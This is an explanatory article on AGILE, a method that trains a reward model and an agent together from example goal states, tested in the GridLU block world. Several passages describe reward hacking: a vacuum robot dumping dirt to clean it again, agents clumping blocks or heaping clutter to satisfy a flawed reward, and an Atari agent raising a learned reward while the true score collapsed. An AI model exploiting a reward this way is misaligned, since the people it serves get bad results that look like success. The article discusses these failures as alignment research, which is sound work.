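# Learning rewards from example goal states for vague instructions

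## Why "tidy the room" has no ready-made reward function

Learning rewards from example goal states is a way to train an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that moves blocks around a screen, to follow instructions. People supply instructions in words, each paired with an example of how the world looks after someone has carried it out. A neural network learns from these pairs to classify whether a situation satisfies an instruction, and the agent learns to produce situations that the network classifies as satisfying the instruction. The method suits instructions like "tidy the room", which people can give in a few words and judge at a glance, but which nobody knows how to check with a program.

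### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of the world, s (where the blocks lie, or what a camera shows), and takes an action, a, such as moving left or closing a gripper. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. The policy, written π, is the part of the agent that chooses the action given the state. A reward function gives the agent a number at every step, and training adjusts the policy so that the sum of these numbers goes up. That sum is the return:

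G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after ten steps adds 0.90 to the return, and the same reward after a hundred steps adds only 0.37. So if the reward is 1 whenever the room is tidy and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to tidy the room quickly and then leave it tidy.

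At first the policy acts more or less at random. Occasionally it gets some reward by chance, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely. The algorithm has to work out which of a hundred earlier actions contributed, so the person only has to specify what the agent should achieve, not how.

But the person writing the reward function has to define the goal completely, as a number that a computer can calculate. Reinforcement learning relies on the user to define the reward function, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls a crucial aspect of the problem. He also discusses the "reward hypothesis", the claim that anything we mean by a goal can be recast as maximising a sum of rewards, and thinks its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps very little here. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018),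 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research proposal mostly from the AI company DeepMind, give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists for any task that somebody could do acceptably. The function rewards the agent if and only if its history (the complete record of what it saw and did) is in the set of all histories that the user would approve of. The proof is sound, but it doesn't help anyone write the function.

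This difficulty is easy to miss in games because the task comes with a reward, such as the score in an Atari game or a win in a board game. Ordering food, answering emails and cleaning rooms have no built-in reward.

### From coloured blocks to a room

An agent that follows instructions needs a policy that takes both the instruction, c, and the state as input. Its reward function must also take both, and return 1 when the state is in the goal set Γ(c), the set of all states in which the instruction has been carried out. Someone therefore has to write a program that can check any instruction the agent might receive against any state it might reach. The program must handle even states nobody anticipated, because an untrained agent reaches them by accident and because training will steer the agent towards any state the program wrongly accepts.

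For "put the red circle above the blue square", the program is short. Suppose the world is a grid and the computer keeps a list of which block is in which cell, with y counting upwards:

```
def red_circle_above_blue_square(state):
    for (x, y) in cells(state, "red", "circle"):
        if (x, y - 1) in cells(state, "blue", "square"):
            return True
    return False
```

Code that rewards an agent for putting one block above another must define "above" more precisely than the instruction does. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, faced this problem when they built a block world to test AGILE, their method for training agents from example goal states. They had to decide, for example, whether a block in the top-right corner is above one in the bottom-left corner. They counted a block as above another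 only if it was in the very next cell up, a choice they describe as arbitrary. On a 5×5 grid like theirs, two blocks can satisfy the instruction in 20 ways under this definition, in 50 ways if "above" means anywhere higher in the same column, and in 250 ways if it means in any higher row.

Once someone has made that choice, though, the problem is solved. The commands in this block world come from a small formal grammar, so one such checker can cover all 990.

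"Tidy the room" comes with neither the list of objects nor the small grammar. The state is likely to be a camera image, so the program must first recognise the objects in it and then decide whether each one is where it belongs. A mug on the desk is fine while someone is drinking from it but clutter the next morning, and a pile of papers on the floor could be rubbish or somebody's filing system. A programmer under time pressure would use a simpler measure, such as the number of objects on the floor, which an agent can reduce to zero by heaping everything on the bed or throwing it out of the window. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook gives a well-known example of the same mistake. If a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

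Bahdanau and colleagues give three more chores of this kind: folding towels, arranging flowers and setting a table. They find it hard to imagine a hard-coded reward function for any of these, but a person would have little trouble judging whether someone had done the job properly. The approach depends on people being able to judge a result even when they can't easily program a reward for it.

An older way to get a computer to follow instructions is to write an interpreter for the language by hand. The famous example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table of blocks, and the program turned commands into procedures for a simulated arm. It handled intricate sentences, but only because Winograd had written the grammar, the word meanings and the facts about blocks himself, for that one table. Bahdanau and colleagues named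 their own block world GridLU after it. They suspect that programming rewards for general instruction-following may prove as hard as writing such an interpreter, which they call notoriously laborious and say some people consider futile. The comparison seems fair. A reward program does not have to plan, since it only has to recognise the finished result, but it still has to interpret the sentence.

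### Three things an instruction can leave open

Calling an instruction underspecified can mean three different things, and examples of the finished result help with them to very different degrees.

An instruction may have many acceptable results. "Arrange the red blocks in a circle" does not specify where the circle goes, and a tidy room can have the books on the shelf in any order. The person who gave the instruction will be happy with any of these results, but the agent has to learn the full set of acceptable states from a limited number of examples that leave out most of them.

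The words may also be unclear, as "above" is, and "tidy" is much less clear. The speaker usually has one reading in mind, so not just any reading will do. If no programmer picks the reading, the data must convey it. Examples can do this quite well. For instance, a network can learn adjacency from enough grids in which the circle sits directly on top of the square, without anyone defining it. Two people who share a flat may disagree about what counts as tidy, which raises the separate question of whose reading the examples should convey. Leike and colleagues deliberately set that question aside and consider one agent working for one user.

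Lastly, a person who asks for a tidy room has other conditions that they would find it odd to have to state: the vase should stay in one piece, the unopened post should be kept and the cat should not be shut in the wardrobe. Leike and colleagues list side effects among the standard ways for a specification to go wrong, because the agent has no incentive to limit effects unrelated to its main objective, even irreversible ones. They also remark that cleaning a room offers more opportunities for damage than choosing music for someone.

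The final state shows when some unstated conditions have been violated, as with a broken vase, but not all of them. A robot that drags furniture about all night and one that works quietly in the afternoon can leave identical rooms. A reward function based only on the final state of the room can't distinguish between them; it would need the history. Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes a reward that depends on the current state and action, or on the latest change of state, although in general a reward function will need to take in more than that.

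### What a person can supply instead of a reward function

If nobody can write the reward function, people have to convey what they want in some other way. The oldest is demonstration, in which a person or an existing expert program does the task while a computer records every state and action. The record can capture some of the unstated conditions. For example, if the demonstrator always walks around the vase, the data includes the detour. But demonstrations are hard to produce, because the demonstrator must be able to do the task well, and with a body that the agent can copy. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that methods which learn instructions from demonstrations usually assume that the demonstrator and the agent act on the world in the same way, which is not a safe assumption for a person and a robot arm. According to Leike and colleagues, demonstrations also tend to limit performance,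 because an agent that follows the user's behaviour typically does not end up far better than the user.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them, by training the policy to output whatever action the expert took in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward the expert was pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does. However, many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards fit equally well. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward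 under which the expert's behaviour stands out most clearly from the alternatives. This narrows the choice but doesn't prove it right, and the 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. Real demonstrations make it harder because they are noisy and sometimes poor.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) objected that many inverse methods run a full round of reinforcement learning every time they adjust the reward, then produce a reward function when the user wanted a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator receives pairs of a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that each pair came from the policy rather than the expert. The policy is trained to minimise log D(s, a) over its steps, which favours behaviour that resembles the expert's. The two networks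 are updated in turn, and in the ideal case training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the expert. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried, while plain copying never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance. Copying did better on one simpler task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. The experts were also trained programs, so these results don't measure how much time or money it takes to collect demonstrations from people.

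Comparisons require much less from the user, who watches two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices. The user needs no skill at the task, and can mark down a clip in which the robot tidies well but knocks over the vase. Leike and colleagues cite successes of this approach in Atari games and simulated movement. But each answer conveys only which of two clips is better, so the user has to give many. The user also has to remain available during training, because the agent keeps producing new behaviour that the earlier answers did not cover.

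An example of the result is a single state, such as a photograph of a laid table or a grid with the blocks in place. The person who supplies it doesn't need to know how a robot would get there, or even to have produced the state themselves, since a labelled picture from elsewhere might do. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that collecting such examples from people would often be much more practical than programming rewards. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because the examples in their experiments came from a program. An example shows which results count and how the speaker meant the words. It doesn't show how the result was reached, so it leaves out any damage that isn't visible in the final state. A set of examples also consists entirely of successes, and a network trained only on successes has no basis for rejecting anything. It needs failures too, which AGILE takes from the agent's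 own attempts.

### Where the idea came from

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues first presented the proposal in *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, on 1 May 2018 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Dzmitry Bahdanau, of the Mila institute in Montreal, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, where his five co-authors were employed. The workshop abstract already contains the main argument, that for vague or ambiguous instructions it can be difficult or impossible either to specify a reward function or to obtain expert behaviour for the agent to imitate. The abstract gives no household example. "Tidy the room" was added the following month, in the abstract of the longer paper that gave AGILE its name, as a command for which programming a reward function would be "challenging or impossible". The experiments do not involve tidying a room, as the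 agent only moves coloured blocks.

AGILE adopts GAIL's adversarial training of a discriminator and a policy, but gives both networks the instruction and gives the discriminator states without actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) classes it as an example of a common design, in which one module links an instruction to a goal state and so generates the reward for a second module that learns to act. Bahdanau and colleagues expected knowledge of what an instruction means to transfer to new circumstances better than knowledge of how to carry it out; a tidy room, for example, looks much the same whichever robot tidied it.

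Later in 2018, Jan Leike, one of the co-authors, made the same division central to a much broader plan. To create agents that behave as their users intend, he, Krueger and others proposed learning the "What?" from user feedback, as a reward model, and leaving the "How?" to reinforcement learning. The feedback can include comparisons, demonstrations and goal-state examples, and the proposal cites Bahdanau and colleagues for the last of these. Because the two parts are separate, a developer can switch to a better learning algorithm without asking the user for feedback again, and can check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault when the agent misbehaves.

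The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, given that networks already learn other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog. It also assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip through a graph that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. Tidying fits the second assumption well, at least for the parts of the job that are visible in the result.

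The first assumption is the more doubtful one. If a reward model captures most but not all of what the user wants, the agent may find a solution that scores well but is bad. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the true game score collapsed. They list the block world of Bahdanau and colleagues among the few cases where a learned reward had proved reliable in practice.

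## How AGILE trains a reward model and an agent together

AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) trains two neural networks together. The reward model takes an instruction and an image of the world and outputs the probability that the image shows a goal state for that instruction. The policy takes the same inputs and chooses the agent's next action. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) describe AGILE most fully in the final version of their paper, renamed *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*.

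### Where the successes and failures come from

The successes come from a fixed dataset, 𝒟, of pairs (c, g), where c is an instruction and g is one goal state for it. For example, c might be "build an L-like shape from red blocks" and g a picture of a grid containing such a shape. The picture shows the L in one position and orientation, with any blue blocks in arbitrary places. A single pair doesn't show which of these details matter, so the reward model has to learn that from many pairs in which the irrelevant details vary.

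The failures come from the agent, which acts in episodes, each with one instruction and a new starting grid. A buffer, ℬ, stores the states s that the agent visits, each paired with that episode's instruction c. In the main experiment the buffer holds up to 100,000 pairs, and new pairs replace old ones once it is full.

The basic version of AGILE labels every stored state as a failure without checking whether it is one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* describes this as an assumption that the states the policy visits are not goal states. The assumption is nearly right at the beginning, because an untrained agent rarely completes an instruction by luck, but it becomes less accurate as the agent improves.

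### The reward model's loss

Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, its loss, as small as possible:

L(φ) = E over ℬ [ −log(1 − D(c, s)) ] + E over 𝒟 [ −log D(c, g) ]

D(c, s) is the reward model's output, a probability between 0 and 1 (plain D is the network, script 𝒟 the dataset). φ is the network's trainable weights, E is the average over the buffer ℬ or the dataset 𝒟, and the logarithms are natural. The term averaged over ℬ is small when the model gives low probabilities to the agent's states, and the term averaged over 𝒟 is small when it gives high probabilities to the examples.

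This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for a yes-or-no classifier. If the model gives an example a probability of 0.9, the example contributes −log 0.9, or 0.11. If it gives 0.9 to one of the agent's states, that state contributes −log 0.1, or 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss than marginal ones. A model that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, so a useful model needs a lower loss than that.

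If a pair of instruction and state makes up a share p of the dataset and a share q of the buffer, the loss is lowest when D = p / (p + q) for that pair. D is then above 0.5 exactly when the pair is more common among the examples than among the agent's states. Most pairs never appear in a real network's training data, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, but the same principle applies. The loss therefore trains the model to compare two frequencies, and the comparison works as a test of success only while the agent seldom succeeds.

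### The agent's reward and return

The agent receives a reward at every step t, which depends on whether the reward model's output is above one half:

r̂ₜ = 1 if D(c, sₜ) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Training then adjusts the policy to make its return as large as possible:

R(θ) = E [ r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + … ] + αH(π)

Here θ is the policy's weights, and sₜ is the state at step t. The hat on r̂ shows that the reward comes from the reward model, not a programmed checker. E is the average over episodes, each of which starts with an instruction and an initial state and then follows the policy's actions. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

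The last term is an entropy bonus, which keeps the agent trying different things. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With five actions, the entropy is log 5, or 1.61, if all five are equally likely, and 0 if the policy always picks the same one. Without such a bonus, the agent can settle early on behavior that earns a little reward and never find anything better. The weight α is only 0.01, so the bonus is at most about 0.016, compared with a reward of 0.1 for a step in an accepted state. Bahdanau and colleagues scale that reward down from 1.

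The episode continues after the agent succeeds, so the agent collects more rewards by reaching an accepted state sooner and staying there. In the main experiment, an episode lasts 30 steps, and an agent that reaches an accepted state at step 10 and stays there collects 21 rewards.

The policy learns the meaning of "above" or "L-like" only from rewards of one or zero. It has no access to the examples or to the reward model's probabilities. A state with a probability of 0.51 gets the same reward as one with 0.99, and a state with 0.49 gets nothing.

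Apart from the source of the reward, the agent's training is ordinary reinforcement learning, and any standard algorithm would work. Bahdanau and colleagues used Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), in which several copies of the agent practise in parallel and share their weights. An extra output of the policy network predicts the return. The update makes an action more likely if the return that follows is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. Using a standard algorithm also let them compare the learned reward with a programmed one while keeping everything else the same.

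### One round of training

Sixteen copies of the program, called workers, run at once. One of them trains the reward model, by repeating these steps:

1. Run the current policy for 15 steps, which is half an episode.
2. Add the resulting pairs of instruction and state to the buffer, removing old pairs if there is no room.
3. Draw 128 examples from the dataset, and enough pairs from the buffer to provide 128 failures.
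4. Compute the loss on these 256 pairs and adjust φ to reduce it.
5. Exchange weights with the other workers.

The other 15 workers train the policy. Each runs the policy for 15 steps, computes the rewards for those steps with the latest reward model, updates θ and exchanges weights. The policy and reward model are trained together rather than one after the other, as in GAIL, Ho and Ermon's imitation method.

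The reward model trains on the agent's old states as well as its new ones. With the settings that worked best, each round adds 15 pairs to the buffer and draws 512 from it, so each pair is drawn about 34 times on average before it leaves the buffer. Letting all the workers write to the buffer, which would fill it with fresher states, made no difference to performance.

### Why the failures have to come from the agent

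Training the reward model on a fixed set of failures before training the agent would be simpler, but the model would learn to reject only those failures. The agent will produce others as it trains.

In the second of AGILE's two block-world tasks, the agent must arrange four blocks into a shape named in the instruction, such as a square or a line. Suppose the reward model's failure examples were a fixed set of grids with the blocks in random places. Only 228 of the 12,650 ways to choose four cells in a 5×5 grid (1.8%) join the cells edge to edge into a single group. A reward model could therefore do very well on the square and line examples by approving any joined-up group, regardless of which shape the instruction asked for. An agent trained against this model would learn to push the blocks into a clump to earn full reward.

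When the failures come from the agent, it is rewarded for clumps only for a while. The clumps go into the buffer, labelled as failures for "square" or "line", and soon make up a large part of it. The reward model can then reduce its loss only by learning what distinguishes a square from other clumps. The agent stops being rewarded for other clumps and has to find something closer to a square. Those attempts also go into the buffer, and this repeated exchange between the agent and the reward model is what makes AGILE adversarial.

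A designer could have prevented the clump problem with a better fixed set, for example by adding pictures of lines labelled as failed squares, but would have had to anticipate the problem. For a tidy room, the set would need pictures of everything stuffed under the duvet, everything pushed behind the sofa, and every other trick an agent might stumble on. The designer doesn't have to predict these failures if the agent supplies them.

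The drawback is that the reward model can use any difference to tell the examples from the agent's states, including ones unrelated to the instruction. If people photograph tidy rooms from the doorway while the robot's camera is at knee height, the model can separate the two perfectly by viewpoint, and the robot will never earn any reward however well it tidies. Bahdanau and colleagues raise this problem for three-dimensional settings, where the agent would see from a different perspective and might have its own body in view. They avoided it in the block world, where the examples and the agent's states are drawn in the same style, with the agent visible in both.

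### Discarding probable successes

As the agent improves, more of the states in the buffer are goal states, in Γ(c), but the loss still treats them as failures. An agent that reaches the goal at step 10 of 30 and stays there spends 70% of its time in goal states, so about 90 of 128 states drawn at random from its episodes would be false negatives, goal states wrongly labelled as failures. These errors make the reward model less accurate, which in turn makes the policy worse.

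AGILE therefore leaves out the states that look most like successes. It ranks the states drawn from the buffer by their score, D(c, s), discards the top share, 1 − ρ, and uses the rest as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues call ρ the anticipated negative rate because it is roughly the share of the agent's states expected to be real failures. Setting ρ to 100% turns off the filtering, which clearly stopped the reward model from learning properly in their early experiments.

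The best results came with ρ = 25%. A batch of 256 needs 128 failures, so the algorithm must draw 128 / 0.25 = 512 states and keep the 128 with the lowest scores.

Anyone reimplementing AGILE from the paper will need to correct the sample size in the pseudocode. Bahdanau and colleagues give it as BS / (2·(1 − ρ)), where BS is the batch size, but it should be BS / (2ρ), because the same pseudocode says that BS/2 states should remain after filtering. With a batch size of 256 and ρ = 25%, the printed formula gives 171 states, and discarding three quarters of them leaves 43 failures instead of 128. The two formulas agree only at ρ = 50%, and the printed one divides by zero at ρ = 100%. The error is probably only in the write-up.

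Discarding three quarters of the data makes sense because most of a skilled agent's states may be successes. If 70% are, a draw of 512 contains about 358 successes, which all fit within the 384 states that the filter discards, provided the reward model ranks them highest. If 90% were successes, the draw would contain about 461, and at least 77 would end up among the 128 supposed failures. The right value of ρ therefore depends on how long the task takes compared with the episode, and on how good the agent becomes.

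The discarded share is also fixed throughout training, although the true share of successes starts near zero. Early on, the 384 discarded states are almost all genuine failures. They are also the highest-scoring failures, such as a circle beside the square instead of above it, which could teach the reward model the most. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that too small a ρ may remove these informative failures. The ranking does adapt usefully as the agent learns, because it covers the whole draw and not each instruction separately. Instructions the agent has mastered tend to fill the discarded share, while those it still gets wrong supply most of the failures.

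A more serious problem is that the filter uses the reward model's own scores to decide which labels to trust. If the agent finds a state that the model wrongly scores highly, the filter may discard it along with the real successes, and then the model never learns to reject it. This weakens the correction that the agent's states were meant to provide. Two things limit the damage. First, real goal states resemble the examples in 𝒟, so training on those examples keeps pushing the scores of real goal states up, while nothing comparable keeps a wrongly accepted state's score high. Second, if the agent spends more than three quarters of its time in the wrongly accepted state, the filter will usually keep some of those visits as examples of failure.

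Bahdanau and colleagues present the filter as a simple heuristic and recommend tuning ρ separately for each task. This is easy in a block world with a programmed checker, because one can try several values and see which agent succeeds most often. A task like tidying has no checker, so somebody would have to judge the results of each trial run by eye. That is still far less work than judging every state the agent visits, but it means people have to provide more than example goal states.

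### What AGILE changes in GAIL

Bahdanau and colleagues list three differences between AGILE and GAIL. AGILE's networks receive an instruction, so one agent can learn many tasks. Its reward model doesn't take actions as input. AGILE also converts the reward model's probability into a reward of 1 or 0, whereas GAIL uses the logarithm of the probability.

An earlier version of the AGILE paper argued that the thresholded reward was preferable to a "GAIL-style reward", which it gave as log D(c, s). An appendix to the final version corrects this formula to −log(1 − D(c, s)). In GAIL, a high D marks the agent's behaviour, so the policy minimises log D. Because a high D in AGILE means a likely success, D has to be replaced with 1 − D. The sign also flips, because AGILE's policy maximises a reward where GAIL's minimises a cost.

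The two logarithms behave very differently:

| Reward model's output, D | AGILE's reward | log D (the mistaken version) | −log(1 − D) (the corrected version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | 4.61 |

With log D, the agent gains most by moving from terrible states to mediocre ones, and almost nothing by going from good to excellent. With the corrected version, the reverse is true, and an agent can keep earning more by finding states with ever more extreme scores. The threshold removes both effects but gives the agent no credit for partial progress. The paper leaves open which reward is best, because Bahdanau and colleagues never ran AGILE with the corrected version, though they expected it to work.

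Another difference, which they don't list, seems at least as important. Ho and Ermon show that, with an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, between the states and actions that the agent goes through and those that the expert goes through. When this distance is zero, the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert and can be discarded.

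AGILE can't aim to match the two distributions, because its examples show only finished results, while the agent starts every episode with the work undone and has to pass through unfinished states. If the reward model's output for goal states fell to 0.5, they would no longer exceed the threshold, and the agent would receive no reward for reaching them. AGILE therefore uses the filter to keep the reward model accurate even after the agent has become good at reaching goal states. This accuracy also matters because Bahdanau and colleagues propose to reuse the model for training other policies.

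### The two network designs

The instructions in these experiments are not English sentences. They come in a formal notation, so that "put a red circle above a blue square" reads:

```
NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)),
          Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))
```

The state is a 56×56-pixel colour image of the 5×5 grid and the walls around it. The networks get no list of blocks, so they have to learn to recognise shapes and colours as well as the meaning of the words.

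Most of the experiments use a design in which the program assembles a network to fit each instruction. There are 12 small modules: three for colours, three for shapes, five for spatial relations and one for the agent itself. For the instruction above, the image first goes through two ordinary image-processing layers, which turn it into a 5×5 map with 64 numbers for each cell. One copy of the map passes through the "circle" module and then the "red" module. Another passes through "square" and then "blue". The "NorthFrom" module combines the two results. Each module computes

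output = max(0, (1 + mₓ) · (W ∗ [left, right]) + bₓ)

where left and right are the maps coming in (a colour or shape module has only one, so the other is all zeros). W ∗ is a convolution, an operation that computes new numbers for each cell from that cell and its eight neighbours, and all 12 modules share the same W. Only mₓ and bₓ belong to the particular word x. They are lists of 64 numbers each, which scale and shift the 64 features of the map. So the network stores what is peculiar to "red" in 128 numbers, against 73,728 in the shared convolution.

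The reward model takes the largest value of each feature anywhere on the final map and feeds these 64 values through a small network to get a probability. Taking the maximum discards position, which suits an instruction like placing a red circle above a blue square, since the pair can be anywhere on the grid. The policy has the same structure but its own weights, plus an extra layer that brings back the original map of the whole scene, presumably because an agent needs to know where it is and what is in its way. The policy outputs a probability for each of five actions.

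This design makes the networks' task much easier. The program supplies the structure of the sentence, including which colour goes with which shape, so the networks only have to learn what the words mean. The convolution also covers immediate neighbours, which suits the definition of "above" as the next cell up. Results with the modular design alone wouldn't show that AGILE can handle language without being given its structure.

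Bahdanau and colleagues therefore tried a simpler design too. A recurrent network (an LSTM) reads the instruction one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary. The final summary determines how to scale and shift the features in each of five ordinary convolutional layers, which process the image. The layers are the same for every instruction, and the network has to learn that "red" goes with "circle" and not with "square". Its success rate was close to that of the modular design. The symbols still came from the formal notation, so this did not test the design on sentences written by people.

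With either design, the reward model needed one more restriction, which Bahdanau and colleagues found crucial. After every update, the program computes the length of each unit's incoming weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length is more than 1, the program divides the weights by it, so that their new length is exactly 1. For example, weights of 3 and 4 have a length of 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8, while weights of 0.3 and 0.4 stay as they are.

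They don't explain why limiting the size of the weights matters so much, but they took the rule from work by Srivastava and others on overfitting, which suggests a reason. The reward model trains on the same examples repeatedly. Without the limit, it could memorise those images, giving them probabilities near 1 and everything else probabilities near 0. Its loss would be low, but an agent that built a correct L in a new corner of the grid would get no reward. Small weights make it harder for the output to differ sharply between two nearly identical images, so a state that closely resembles the examples is more likely to earn the reward too.

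## What AGILE learned in a block world, and whether its reward could be reused

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a block world on a 5×5 grid with walls around it. The grid contains a few blocks, each a circle, triangle or square in red, blue or green. The agent moves like a cursor, one cell at a time, and can pick up a block, carry it and drop it elsewhere. It can pass over other blocks when it isn't carrying one, but it can't enter an occupied cell when it is, which matters a lot once the grid fills up.

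The world has two tasks. In GridLU-Relations, the agent has to bring about a spatial relation, such as a red circle above a blue square. Bahdanau and colleagues programmed a checker for this task, so they could measure how close the learned reward came to the true one. In GridLU-Arrangements, the agent has to build shapes out of four blocks, and they deliberately wrote no checker for it.

### Spatial relations

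An instruction can pick out a block by its shape, its colour or both, which gives 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 descriptions. Of the 990 instructions, 150 relate the agent to a block and 840 relate two blocks. Each episode starts with the blocks the instruction mentions and one irrelevant block, all in random cells. There are at least 17 million combinations of instruction and starting grid, too many to memorise. An episode succeeds if it ends in a goal state.

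AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes without using the checker's reward. The best agent trained on that reward succeeded in 99.9%, but it was also trained in reward prediction, which meant replaying the moments before a reward and predicting whether one would follow. Ordinary A3C, trained on the checker's reward without reward prediction, learned the task less easily than AGILE did. With the simpler network design, which takes the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols, AGILE reached 97.5% and trained almost as fast as a reward-prediction agent of the same design.

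AGILE solved around 60% of episodes with 8,000 examples, or about eight per instruction, but needed about 130,000 for its best result. A program generated these, but a person taking a minute for each would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. That is far more work than writing a checker of a few lines. It might be worth doing for a task with no possible checker, although a household chore would presumably need more examples than a task on a 5×5 grid.

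The results also depended on ρ, the share of the agent's states that AGILE uses as failures. With ρ at 25%, performance stayed stable for all 500 million steps of training. With larger values, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100–200 million steps. By then it was succeeding often, so too many of the states used as failures were actually successes. The reward model began to make more false positives, though one would expect training it to reject some successes to produce false negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't separate the examples from the agent's real successes also becomes worse at separating either from near misses.

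### How a wrong reward can help

Surprisingly, the agent learned more easily from the reward model than from the actual reward. Bahdanau and colleagues think the model's errors helped. For the first 20 million steps, 20–50% of its judgements were false positives, depending on ρ, while false negatives stayed below 3% throughout.

Under the true reward, an untrained agent gets no reward until it happens to pick up the right block, carry it to the right cell and drop it there. An early reward model hasn't yet learned exactly what "above" requires, so it might also reward a circle two cells away from the square, which gives the agent something to learn from. Once the reward model learns to reject such near misses, the agent has to get closer. This creates a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks, without anyone having to design it.

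The evidence for this is circumstantial. The false positives came at the right time to help, and reward prediction, which also helps an agent learn from rare rewards, improved A3C a great deal. So rare rewards do seem to have been the obstacle. But Bahdanau and colleagues don't report training an agent on the true reward with some false positives mixed in. They had the checker, so this would have been easy to test. If the hypothesis is right, that agent should learn faster than one whose rewards are always correct.

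### Shapes, with nobody checking

The arrangements task has nine words for shapes, including "square", "circle", "snake" and "disconnected". Half of the episodes start with four blocks of one colour, and the instruction is just the word. The other half start with four blocks of one colour and four of another, and the instruction also names the colour to use. There are 36 instructions in total, 9 without a colour and 27 with one.

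To produce the example goal states, Bahdanau and colleagues drew patterns for each word and had a program shift, rotate, mirror and recolour them at random. They trained AGILE ten times on 100,000 of these examples and kept the run whose policy earned the most reward from its own reward model, a choice that requires no checker. They then judged by eye whether the agent had built the right shape in the final grids of 200 episodes. It had succeeded in 58% of episodes overall, including 92% of those with four blocks and 24% of those with eight.

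According to Bahdanau and colleagues, the agent usually worked towards the right shape in the eight-block episodes, but blocks of the other colour got in the way and it couldn't recover. The rules of the world make this plausible. Eight blocks fill about a third of the grid, and a carrying agent has to go around all of them. If the four unwanted blocks are in random cells, any given placement of the shape is free of them only 47% of the time. So the reward model may have been right about the goal while the policy failed to reach it. But without a checker, they couldn't track the reward model's accuracy during training, and it may have caused some of the failures.

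The paper puts the number of goal states at about 390 million and notes that 100,000 examples, less than 0.3% of them, were enough. The true share is about ten times smaller still, 0.03%. This sounds like an impressive feat of generalisation, but most of the 390 million comes from details that don't matter:

434 placements of the shape × 3 colours × 25 agent positions × 5,985 placements of the other blocks × 2 colours for them ≈ 390 million

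The reward model had to learn the 434 placements and ignore the rest. In 100,000 examples, each placement in each colour would appear about 77 times on average.

Without the other blocks, the four-block episodes have only 434 × 3 × 25 = 32,550 goal states. Bahdanau and colleagues drew the examples from the same distribution as the episodes, so about half of them, 50,000, should have shown four blocks. Even with many repeats, these would cover most of the goal states. The agent's 92% is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can recognise a result unlike any it has trained on. The eight-block episodes do test this, since the other blocks are almost never in the same places twice, but the agent usually failed in them.

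The experiment is also a limited test of vagueness. It covers instructions with many acceptable results, and AGILE handled those reasonably well. The agent could build its square anywhere, in any colour that the instruction allowed. But the generator fixed one sharp meaning for each word in advance. The paper counts 17 placements for "disconnected", although there are 1,987 ways to place four blocks on this grid so that no two touch, even at a corner. Somebody who asked for disconnected blocks would presumably be happy with any of these. It is fine to teach a narrower reading, since the examples are there to convey the intended one, but real examples of a vague word would be less consistent. Two people sorting photographs into tidy and untidy rooms would put some of the same rooms in different piles, and no two examples in GridLU ever conflict like that.

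The task doesn't test unstated conditions either, because the grid contains nothing the agent could break. The agent practised all 36 instructions, so the result can't show how it would handle a new shape word.

Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that they could, in theory, have written a checker. A program that compares the grid with the 434 placements would be enough. They left it out to simulate a task where writing a checker is impossible. The simulation is fairly faithful, since neither the training nor the choice of the best run relied on a checker, except that they took most of the training settings from the relations task, where they did have one.

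### Changing the world after training

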